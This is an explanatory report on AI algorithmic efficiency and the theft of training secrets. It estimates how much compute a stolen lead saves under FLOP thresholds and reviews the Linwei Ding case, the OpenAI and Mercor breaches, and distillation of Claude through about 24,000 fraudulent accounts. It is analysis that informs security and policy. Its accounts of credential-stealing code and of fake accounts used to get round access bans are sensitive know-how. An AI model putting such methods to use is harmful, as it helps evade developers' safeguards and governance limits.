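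Scher's result differs from that of Ho and colleagues partly because he measured how little computing a developer needs to repeat a capability that already exists. A developer who repeats a result knows that it is possible and can often train on the outputs of the model that first achieved it. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, but Scher kept them, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. His data also start in 2023 and include reasoning models, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining.

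### The dispute over the higher figures

Scher publicly answered objections to his result after he published it. One critic thought that two inefficient models had produced it. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used a lot of compute for their ability, so later models of equal ability look very efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that explanation but still doubted the method, because the slopes at individual levels ranged from almost no progress to figures in the quadrillions, depending on which models Scher included. Scher agreed that nobody should trust an exact figure from such data, but maintained that even the lower results were mostly above 3.

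Epoch AI gives an example of how the absurd slopes arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold every month, or 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. But the gap came from differences between two companies' training runs rather than from a month of progress.

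Benchmark tuning is a more lasting problem, and test questions also leak into training data over the years. Both inflate newer models' scores, which makes their smaller training runs look more efficient than they are. The critic thought that tuning mattered and that leaked questions probably didn't matter much. Scher accepted both as limitations, and the size of the bias is unknown. A regulator who cares about what a model can do outside the test should discount Scher's figure to account for this bias.

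Scher and the critic disagreed more about reasoning training. Scher counted it as progress like any other, as an earlier analyst would have counted the transformer. The critic replied that reasoning models, with their long workings, shift some of the computing from training to use. One of Scher's checks shows this shift. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B. It scored higher and, by his calculation, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model. But running the index's tests cost about $38 with the new model and about $3 with the old one. Scher thought that running costs seldom matter for dangerous uses, and cited research in which a language model produced working cyber attacks for about $24 each. The critic answered that they do matter for ordinary, economically useful tasks. Running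 costs don't affect the saving under a legal limit that counts only training FLOP.

Scher's and the critic's predictions ended up fairly close. Scher had predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall twentyfold in the year to September 2026. The critic predicted a fall of about thirteenfold, though he thought the test would overstate real progress. Current scores don't show who was closer, because Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder. DeepSeek's model scored 66 on the old version, while the best closed model scored only 60 on the newer one in June 2026, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online tracker.

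Epoch AI's newsletter essay puts the rate at about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and stresses that this is a personal guess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and got a lower figure of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But it studied whether AI could speed up its own development, and its main input was the compute needed to run a finished model at a fixed score on a science test, so its figure is weak evidence about training. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several estimates of around 3 to 4 agree by accident, because some concern training and one concerns the price of using models, which has fallen mostly through distillation.

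*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes the whole range of rates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After two years, the lowest rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 9 and the highest by a factor of 3,600.

### From months to a multiplier

The conversion from a lead to a multiplier is compound growth:

multiplier = (yearly rate) ^ (lead in years)

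With a rate of 6 a year and a lead of four months, or a third of a year, the multiplier is the cube root of 6, about 1.8. A developer who switched from the follower's methods to the leader's would need 45% less compute for the same model.

The best measurements of the lead compare open-weight models, whose weights their developers publish, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the owner's service. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier figure was three months and 7 points. In June 2026 the online tracker showed a similar gap, matching GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

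Newer and more specialised tests show a longer lag. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The gap was about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Comparisons on private tests, which developers can't train for, have also suggested that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. Four and seven months are therefore reasonable low and high estimates of the lead.

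The table shows the multiplier for these leads and for two longer ones.

| Lead | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 20 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| 24 months | 9 | 36 | 400 | 3,600 |

The two right-hand columns are a poor guide to theft because Scher's rates include what followers gain by training on the outputs of stronger models, which they can often do without stealing any method. The progress that Ho and colleagues tried to measure, 6 to 9 times a year, is closer to what a thief takes from the leader. Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year, which also covers post-training, would give a multiplier of 2.2 for a four-month lead and 3.8 for a seven-month lead. So the formula suggests that a complete theft from a leading developer would cut a follower's final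 training run to between a half and a quarter of its size.

### Why the real saving is probably smaller

The formula counts everything the leader learned during the lead as a gain from the theft. Some of that is already public, and some will be within months, as when Moonshot AI published its corrections to Muon. Suppose half of the yearly progress, measured in orders of magnitude, came from open research that the follower reads anyway. With a rate of 6 and a four-month lead, the stolen part would then give a multiplier of only 1.35 instead of 1.8. Nobody has measured the share that comes from open research. It has probably fallen since the leading companies stopped publishing their main results, which makes the secrets more valuable than in the years the 2024 estimate covers.

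Savings from separate techniques also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues removed or changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each saved. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM architecture, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9 times. A follower who already uses most of the good techniques should expect a similar overlap with a stolen one. The technique may have doubled efficiency for the company that first tested it but add much less to what the thief already uses.

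The same experiments cast doubt on the yearly rate. For small runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, even with generous allowances for better data and other techniques they hadn't tested. They reached a 3,360-fold gain only by extrapolating to runs of about 10²² FLOP, where the transformer's advantage is larger. That gain works out to 2.1 times a year, and much of it came from developers running the same few ideas at a larger scale. If so, elapsed time is a misleading measure of progress in methods, because a leader that is seven months ahead may have discovered little in those months and simply trained on more chips.

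The result also changes with the starting point. A mixture-of-experts transformer appears to improve by 63% a year as runs grow when measured against an LSTM, but it has a constant advantage of about twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer. Any serious follower already trains transformers, so a rate measured from the methods of 2012 probably exaggerates the distance between two of today's developers. These figures are extrapolations from very small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues ran none on data quality or reasoning training, where recent secrets may well lie.

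The measured lag is a gap in capability, and chips account for part of it. The figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough division. Leading models gained 0.55 points of capability a year, which, with k at 0.168, corresponds to a 26-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Methods contributed a factor of about 6 and larger training runs a factor of about 4.5. The factor for larger runs is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives. At 26-fold growth a year, a follower four months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute, from all causes together.

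A follower with methods as good as the leader's would show exactly this lag if its training runs were three times smaller. Followers do have far less to spend. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research computing. If their training runs differed by anything like that ratio, the difference in computing alone would predict a larger lag than the one observed. Either Z.ai's methods would then already be excellent, or distillation and benchmark tuning would have raised its scores. In the second case, there would be more to steal than the lag suggests.

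In other cases, the table's figures are too low. If a follower has as many chips as the leader, methods would account for the whole factor of 3 rather than the 1.8 in the table. Lags between released models also leave out whatever the leader has discovered since its last release. And companies can differ widely at a single date, as the fivefold difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of it came from better methods. The table's figures are therefore an upper bound for a typical follower with fewer chips and a good grasp of the published research, but not for a rich developer with poor methods.

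### Are the secrets worth a cluster ten times larger?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest claim for the value of such secrets. He wrote in 2024 that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that American companies were failing to protect them from China. He called this a much bigger matter than American export controls on AI chips.

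He assumed a modest rate of improvement in compute efficiency, about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, plus further gains from post-training. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He reached advantages that large by expecting American developers to be years ahead, since they had stopped publishing and a few of them would pull away from everyone else. That part of the forecast has not come true so far. More than two years later, the measured lags are three to seven months, and even at Scher's rate of 60-fold a year, a seven-month lead barely produces a factor of 10. A factor of 100 in seven months would require methods to improve about 2,700-fold a year.

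Followers may have kept up partly because secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared. If so, theft has already helped shorten the lag, and a company that suddenly secured its methods might pull further ahead. It's impossible to tell from the lag alone whether it is short because of theft or because of open research, distillation and independent discovery.

He also argued that averages are misleading, because a few discoveries make a new kind of progress possible and a country without them would be stuck. Reasoning training was one such discovery. Epoch AI estimates that its early gain on mathematics and science tests was equivalent to roughly ten times the pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. A rival that stole the method before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, could therefore have gained something like the benefit of Aschenbrenner's tenfold cluster from one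 idea. But the advantage would have been brief, because DeepSeek came close to o1 within months of its release, with less training compute.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with export controls holds up better than his comparison with clusters. He guessed that the controls roughly triple the cost of computing for Chinese developers. If training methods become 6 to 10 times more efficient each year, stealing an entire lead of four to seven months would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 1.8 to 3.8, before the deductions above. A thief could therefore offset much of the added cost.

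## What has been stolen from AI developers so far?

The public record of theft from AI developers consists of one engineer's criminal convictions, a few civil lawsuits, two known break-ins and many accusations. In most of these cases, either no training recipe was taken or nobody has publicly shown that one was. Stolen material matters for a compute threshold if it reduces the FLOP needed for a training run, as a better optimiser or data pipeline does, but not if it only saves chips, money or time.

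### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying its confidential files to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and then set up his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

According to the Justice Department's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, the stolen files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the software through which the chips communicate, the software that organises thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a network card Google designed for these machines. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files at more than 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei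 Ding?* cites an expanded indictment with more than 1,000. The evidence at trial came to more than 2,000 pages.

Google didn't notice the copying while it was happening. According to the indictment, the company learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched its network records and found the uploads, about nineteen months after the first one. Prosecutors also said an intern had used Ding's badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work.

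In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage law requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the copying had ended. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government".

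On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and went above the standard range of zero to six months, though each theft count carries a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. It had announced the verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, which is no longer true unless the appeal succeeds.

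In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

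Ding's files would do little to bring a training run under a FLOP threshold. They concerned the machines on which Google trains models, and the Justice Department's list includes no better optimiser, data mix or post-training method. Good software for coordinating chips raises utilisation, which saves chip-hours but not FLOP. The files could have helped a rival hide a building full of chips a little better or build a large cluster sooner. Ding's own sales pitch was the faster build. According to a Zhisuan document, experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform meant that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Zhisuan did develop a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times, but the Justice Department's account of the trial mentions no model trained with Google's material.

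### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies have also accused each other of theft when employees change jobs. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away several xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds and runs its data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it included too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it.

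The dismissal shows how hard it is to prove that a method has moved from one company to another. xAI could point to files on a former employee's devices. But to win against the new employer, OpenAI, it also had to show that OpenAI had sought or used the secrets, and the evidence for that would be inside OpenAI.

The data supplier Scale AI brought a similar suit in September 2025 against its competitor Mercor and a former Scale employee, alleging that the employee had taken more than 100 documents about Scale's dealings with customers. Such documents might help a competitor win contracts, but they wouldn't reduce the computing needed to train a model.

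Most of what an engineer takes to a new employer never reaches a court. Trade-secret law protects specific information that a company keeps secret, but leaves people free to use their general skill and experience. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, also refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. An engineer who remembers that an approach failed at scale can save the next employer from repeating the experiments, without copying a file. The amount of compute this has saved is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the lawsuits, because companies sue over downloads they can trace.

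### The intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. According to a New York Times report of July 2024, he took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and did not inform the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

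Of the known cases, this one comes closest to the theft of an algorithmic insight. Engineers used the forum to discuss methods in ordinary language, and RAND's analysts thought a compact insight could leak in that form. The timing also made the discussions valuable. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's architecture, training methods and training compute, so its staff were discussing things outsiders could not read about elsewhere.

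Nobody outside OpenAI knows which discussions the hacker read, or whether he passed them on. If he was an individual without a computing cluster, he could not have used a training method himself. The executives may be wrong about who he was, and OpenAI had an interest in a harmless explanation. After the hack, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from the Chinese government.

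### The Mercor breach

Mercor, the company that Scale AI sued, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and grade training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers of people who installed the library. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data.

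The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks down the stolen data, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims. About three terabytes were video interviews and identity documents, 939 gigabytes were source code, and 211 gigabytes were a user database. The interviews and identity documents, roughly three quarters of the data by volume, would be useless for training a model more cheaply. Any customer projects among the rest would be of more interest. Drawing on reporting by Wired, The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed criteria for selecting data, instructions for labelling it and training strategies.

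If a rival did obtain that material, much of it would be post-training know-how, which could most weaken a FLOP threshold. A set of expert-written problems with a grading scheme is also hard to make, so stealing one would save the rival a great deal of money and some trial runs.

Mercor has not confirmed that the stolen data included its customers' material. Meta paused its work with the company, and OpenAI began an investigation but continued its projects. Either decision would be a sensible precaution whatever the hackers had taken. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says outsiders don't know how much labelled data or process knowledge leaked. He reports that the data was on sale for an alleged $1 million and that the seller could sell it again, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. He takes this as a sign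 that the data would be a bargain for a rival. The price could equally mean that the sellers had little that a developer would want.

Chinese developers can also buy similar goods legally. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that at least nine American data companies sell Chinese AI developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. Some of it consists of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a grade. For example, a vendor might build a copy of a slide-making program and have consultants write the rules for judging the slides.

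The founders of Scale AI and another competitor, Micro1, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian news report based on Forbes. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients but said they made up less than 1% of revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If a developer can buy an environment as good as its rival's, stealing the rival's saves it money but no compute.

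### How a stronger model's answers replace compute

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a developer's systems. In its classic form, used for DistilBERT, a smaller model (the student) learns from the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible token at each position in the text. Customers of a commercial AI service normally see only the finished text, but they can still collect many questions and answers and fine-tune their own model to produce similar answers.

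Training on a teacher's solutions saves compute because the teacher's owner has already done the search. In reinforcement learning, most of a model's attempts may be wrong, and often the only feedback on each is whether the final answer was right. A good solution from a teacher shows the student the right next step at every token, so the student's developer avoids the chip-hours that failed attempts would have taken.

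DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 compared two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another on solutions written by R1. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the first copy solved 47% of the problems and the second 72.6%. DeepSeek owned R1, so no theft was involved, and it had to pay to train R1 first. A developer who can query a similar model owned by someone else avoids that expense.

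The number of examples can be small. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about seven chip-hours, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. The Qwen model was already good at mathematics, which helps explain why so little training was enough, and the gain in mathematics doesn't imply a similar gain on other kinds of problem.

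A stronger model can also serve as a grader. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and no simple program can grade an essay or a business plan. A developer can send the attempts to a rival's model with a list of criteria and train on the grades it returns.

Distillation does not reveal how the developer trained the teacher model. Someone who steals a training recipe can reuse it for a larger model, while a distiller has to collect new answers each time the teacher improves. A student model that only imitates also tends to stay at or below the teacher's level on the tasks it copies.

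### Anthropic's accusation and China's reply

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaching its terms of use and its ban on access from China. Kannegieter notes that OpenAI raised similar concerns in a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

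The table gives Anthropic's figures for each company. Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so the last column is based on an assumed 2,000 to 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the questions aimed at, according to Anthropic | Assumed amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against criteria | 0.3–1.5 billion tokens |
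| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, operating a computer | 7–34 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | 26–130 billion tokens |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't verify the attribution. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, and cited the episode in support of them. Its account could still be true. Companies that sell access to a model keep detailed records of who uses it, and Anthropic is better placed to notice bulk questioning than Google was to notice Ding.

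In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation. The advisory gives the concern official backing, but it is a warning, and no accused company has had the chance to contest it as it could a charge in court. China replied that distillation is common practice.

China is right about the technique. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and American companies do it routinely. The American complaint is about permission. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic says the accounts in its report were opened under false pretences.

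It is less clear whether that is legally theft. Violating terms of use is a breach of contract, but an American company would struggle to enforce the contract against a developer in China. Copyright offers little help because the US Copyright Office does not consider text written by a machine alone to be protected. Federal trade-secret law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, but not to obtain it by misrepresentation. A company could therefore argue that using fake accounts turns lawful study into theft, but it would first have to persuade a court that the answers it sells to millions of customers contain a secret.

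### How much distillation helps

The exchanges in Anthropic's account contain too little text to replace a pretraining run. Under the longer assumption, all 16 million come to about 160 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. They could matter a good deal in post-training if the questions were well chosen, because post-training can use much smaller datasets. *s1* used 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 to distil R1 into smaller models, so even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are a substantial collection.

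The compute saved in the final training run depends on how much post-training would have used without the teacher model. DeepSeek reported in Nature that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 H800-hours, around 5% of the chip-hours used for V3. Replacing that whole stage with a rival's answers would have cut the total for both stages by about 5%. That figure dates from early 2025, before companies began spending far more on reinforcement learning, and it excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran to learn how to do it. A developer would save more by pretraining a smaller model and using distilled answers to make up the difference in capability.

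Judging by these figures, distillation probably explains some of the speed with which followers catch up on particular skills, such as coding with software tools, and it may raise their public test scores more than their general ability. It is unlikely to explain how they pretrain competitive models with the chips they have.

### Has a stolen recipe ever made a known run cheaper?

No public evidence shows that a model has been trained with stolen methods. The best-known candidate is DeepSeek-V3, whose low cost surprised the industry. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In material published with its Nature paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that its pretraining text, collected from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them on purpose. Either way, the dispute concerns data rather than training methods.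 V3 took one-eleventh as much FLOP to train as Llama 3.1 405B because of its mixture-of-experts design, which was a published idea, and DeepSeek described its own version openly. Distilled text may have helped V3 perform well for its size, but nobody has measured by how much.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, has said that spies are inside the laboratories. Amodei, at the March 2025 event where he spoke of $100 million secrets, said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and that they might be succeeding. Both men have worked where such things would come to light, so their suspicions deserve some weight. But the presence of a spy in a company doesn't establish that a particular method was stolen, and neither man's statement includes details of a method, a buyer or a training run.

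The lack of evidence is only weak evidence that theft hasn't happened. OpenAI kept its breach from the public for more than a year. Google found Ding's uploads because he advertised his new company at a conference, and a more discreet thief might have given it no reason to look. A developer who trained with a stolen method would have a strong incentive to claim the method as its own.

Proof that a rival company used a stolen method would probably have to come from inside that company, through copied code, internal messages or a witness. Ding's prosecutors had evidence of the theft itself from network records, pitches to investors and a trail of files. Outsiders could also look for a model that performs better than its training compute and the published methods can explain. Such a model would be a reason for suspicion, but its developer might have found the technique independently.

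## Could a rival rediscover the techniques anyway, or fail to use them once stolen?

A stolen method saves a rival computing only if the rival would not soon have found it anyway and can make it work. Published research provides evidence on both conditions, including how much computing researchers used to develop techniques that are now widely known, and cases in which capable people had a method but couldn't get it to work or didn't recognize its value.

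### What it took to find today's techniques

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025), a MIRI study, lists 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train models for the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The table gives examples, with the hardware converted to H100 chips at his rate of about 1,000 trillion operations per second each.

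| Technique | Year | FLOP used in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | less than one |
| PTD-P, a way to split training across a large cluster | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 to 3 |
| *Chinchilla* scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | unknown |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | unknown |
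| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unknown |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 could have been developed under a cap on researchers' computing. A cap equal to the FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have allowed about half. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for such research. If so, those states have less need to steal the techniques.

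The compute needed to develop a technique has trended strongly upward, though, which the average doesn't show. Nine of the 36 techniques took negligible compute. Eight of those nine perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could test them in a few steps without training a whole model. Such techniques mostly save time and memory, and wouldn't help a rival get under a compute threshold, whether it found them or stole them. Of the other 27, twelve took more than 10²² FLOP, and eleven of those twelve date from 2022 or later. Seven of the eight techniques from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP.

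Barnett estimates that the FLOP used to develop a new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine techniques that needed a negligible amount. If that growth continued, the median technique of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. That is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025, but far more than a single server could handle. The secrets a thief might want today probably resemble the techniques of 2024 more than those of 2017, so the finding that half of the techniques needed little computation makes rediscovery look easier than it now is.

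His figures also cover only published successes. They leave out failed attempts and early exploration, though experiments take up most of the research compute at companies like OpenAI. They also exclude closed laboratories, post-training, and the later work that confirmed each technique on bigger models. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so they could develop the same techniques with less compute than the inventors used.

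Followers do invent some techniques themselves. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 that Barnett listed for V3, although he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

### Techniques whose benefit grows with scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a paper by University of Chicago researchers, gives a less reassuring view of discovering techniques with little compute. It calls a technique compute-independent if it helps about equally at every size, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm in small runs but helps in large ones. The compute-independent group includes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, with multipliers of about 1.7 each. Multipliers in the compute-dependent group are much larger, including 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, though the 11 comes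 from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which also differ in many other ways.

Henry Josephson, one of the Chicago researchers, concludes in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), that the largest advances of the past "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He guesses that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

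The experiments behind this were small. The team trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights and measured how much compute each technique saved. Sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only some of the earlier ones, needed almost twice the compute of the plain model at the smaller size and about 4% more at the larger. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, went from needing about 50% more compute to 7% more. That pattern fits the theory, but neither technique beat the plain model at either size, so the tests never reached the scale at which the benefit should appear. The team did not test mixture-of-experts. The supposedly compute-independent techniques, applied together, saved 3.5-fold on the small model but only 1.8-fold on the larger one, which the theory doesn't predict.

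The history of the transformer supports Barnett on discovery and the Chicago group on how the benefit grows with compute. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016. In one of their translation tests, the basic transformer matched or beat the best earlier model using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for that model, so its advantage was obvious in runs that are tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the older LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels to about 350-fold at 2023 levels, though the later figure is an extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* is more careful than Josephson's post, and allows that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent technique in small experiments.

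The expensive part, then, is learning which promising ideas still work in a large run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Small tests can also make a useful idea look unimportant. When multi-query attention came out in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and developers adopted it slowly. It later became standard in several large models because it makes them much faster to run.

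Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks developers can extrapolate from small experiments and notes that progress has not slowed even though few developers can now afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that experiments called "small" are now larger. At a leading company, one may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects.

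The experiments in the paper that introduced DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twenty-eighth of the amount used in V3's final training run. The cluster that trained V3 in 57 days could therefore repeat a study of that size in about two days, or somewhat longer in practice. A rival developer with such a cluster has enough computing power to confirm any particular idea, but not to check hundreds of candidates to find the few that work, and OpenAI can check far more candidates than such a rival can.

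### Which secrets are worth stealing

If Barnett and the Chicago group are both broadly right, theft is most valuable for techniques that only large experiments can find or confirm. A rival can discover a better normalisation method on a few chips. But it can take a very large number of FLOP to establish a rule for dividing a huge budget between model size and data, or to find the settings that keep a long reinforcement-learning stage from going wrong, and either can be written down in a few lines. The same can be true of a list of failed ideas, which would spare a rival a good part of the search.

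Large experiments can also give the wrong answer. OpenAI's 2020 advice to favour model size over data was wrong, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in its tests, leaving some weights out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of every run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected *Chinchilla* ratio cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. A developer who trusted OpenAI's rule in 2021 repeated its mistake, and a thief runs the same risk while being less able to ask questions.

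Outsiders can also learn part of a secret by using the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A rival that knows an approach works can focus its experiments on it.

Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company* goes further and expresses doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce". It argues that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Those developers keep some things secret, such as their data mixes, but the essay treats these as not very important. The essay is mainly about whether inside knowledge matters for AI safety, and its argument has a gap, because the short lag could also be due to distillation or successful theft.

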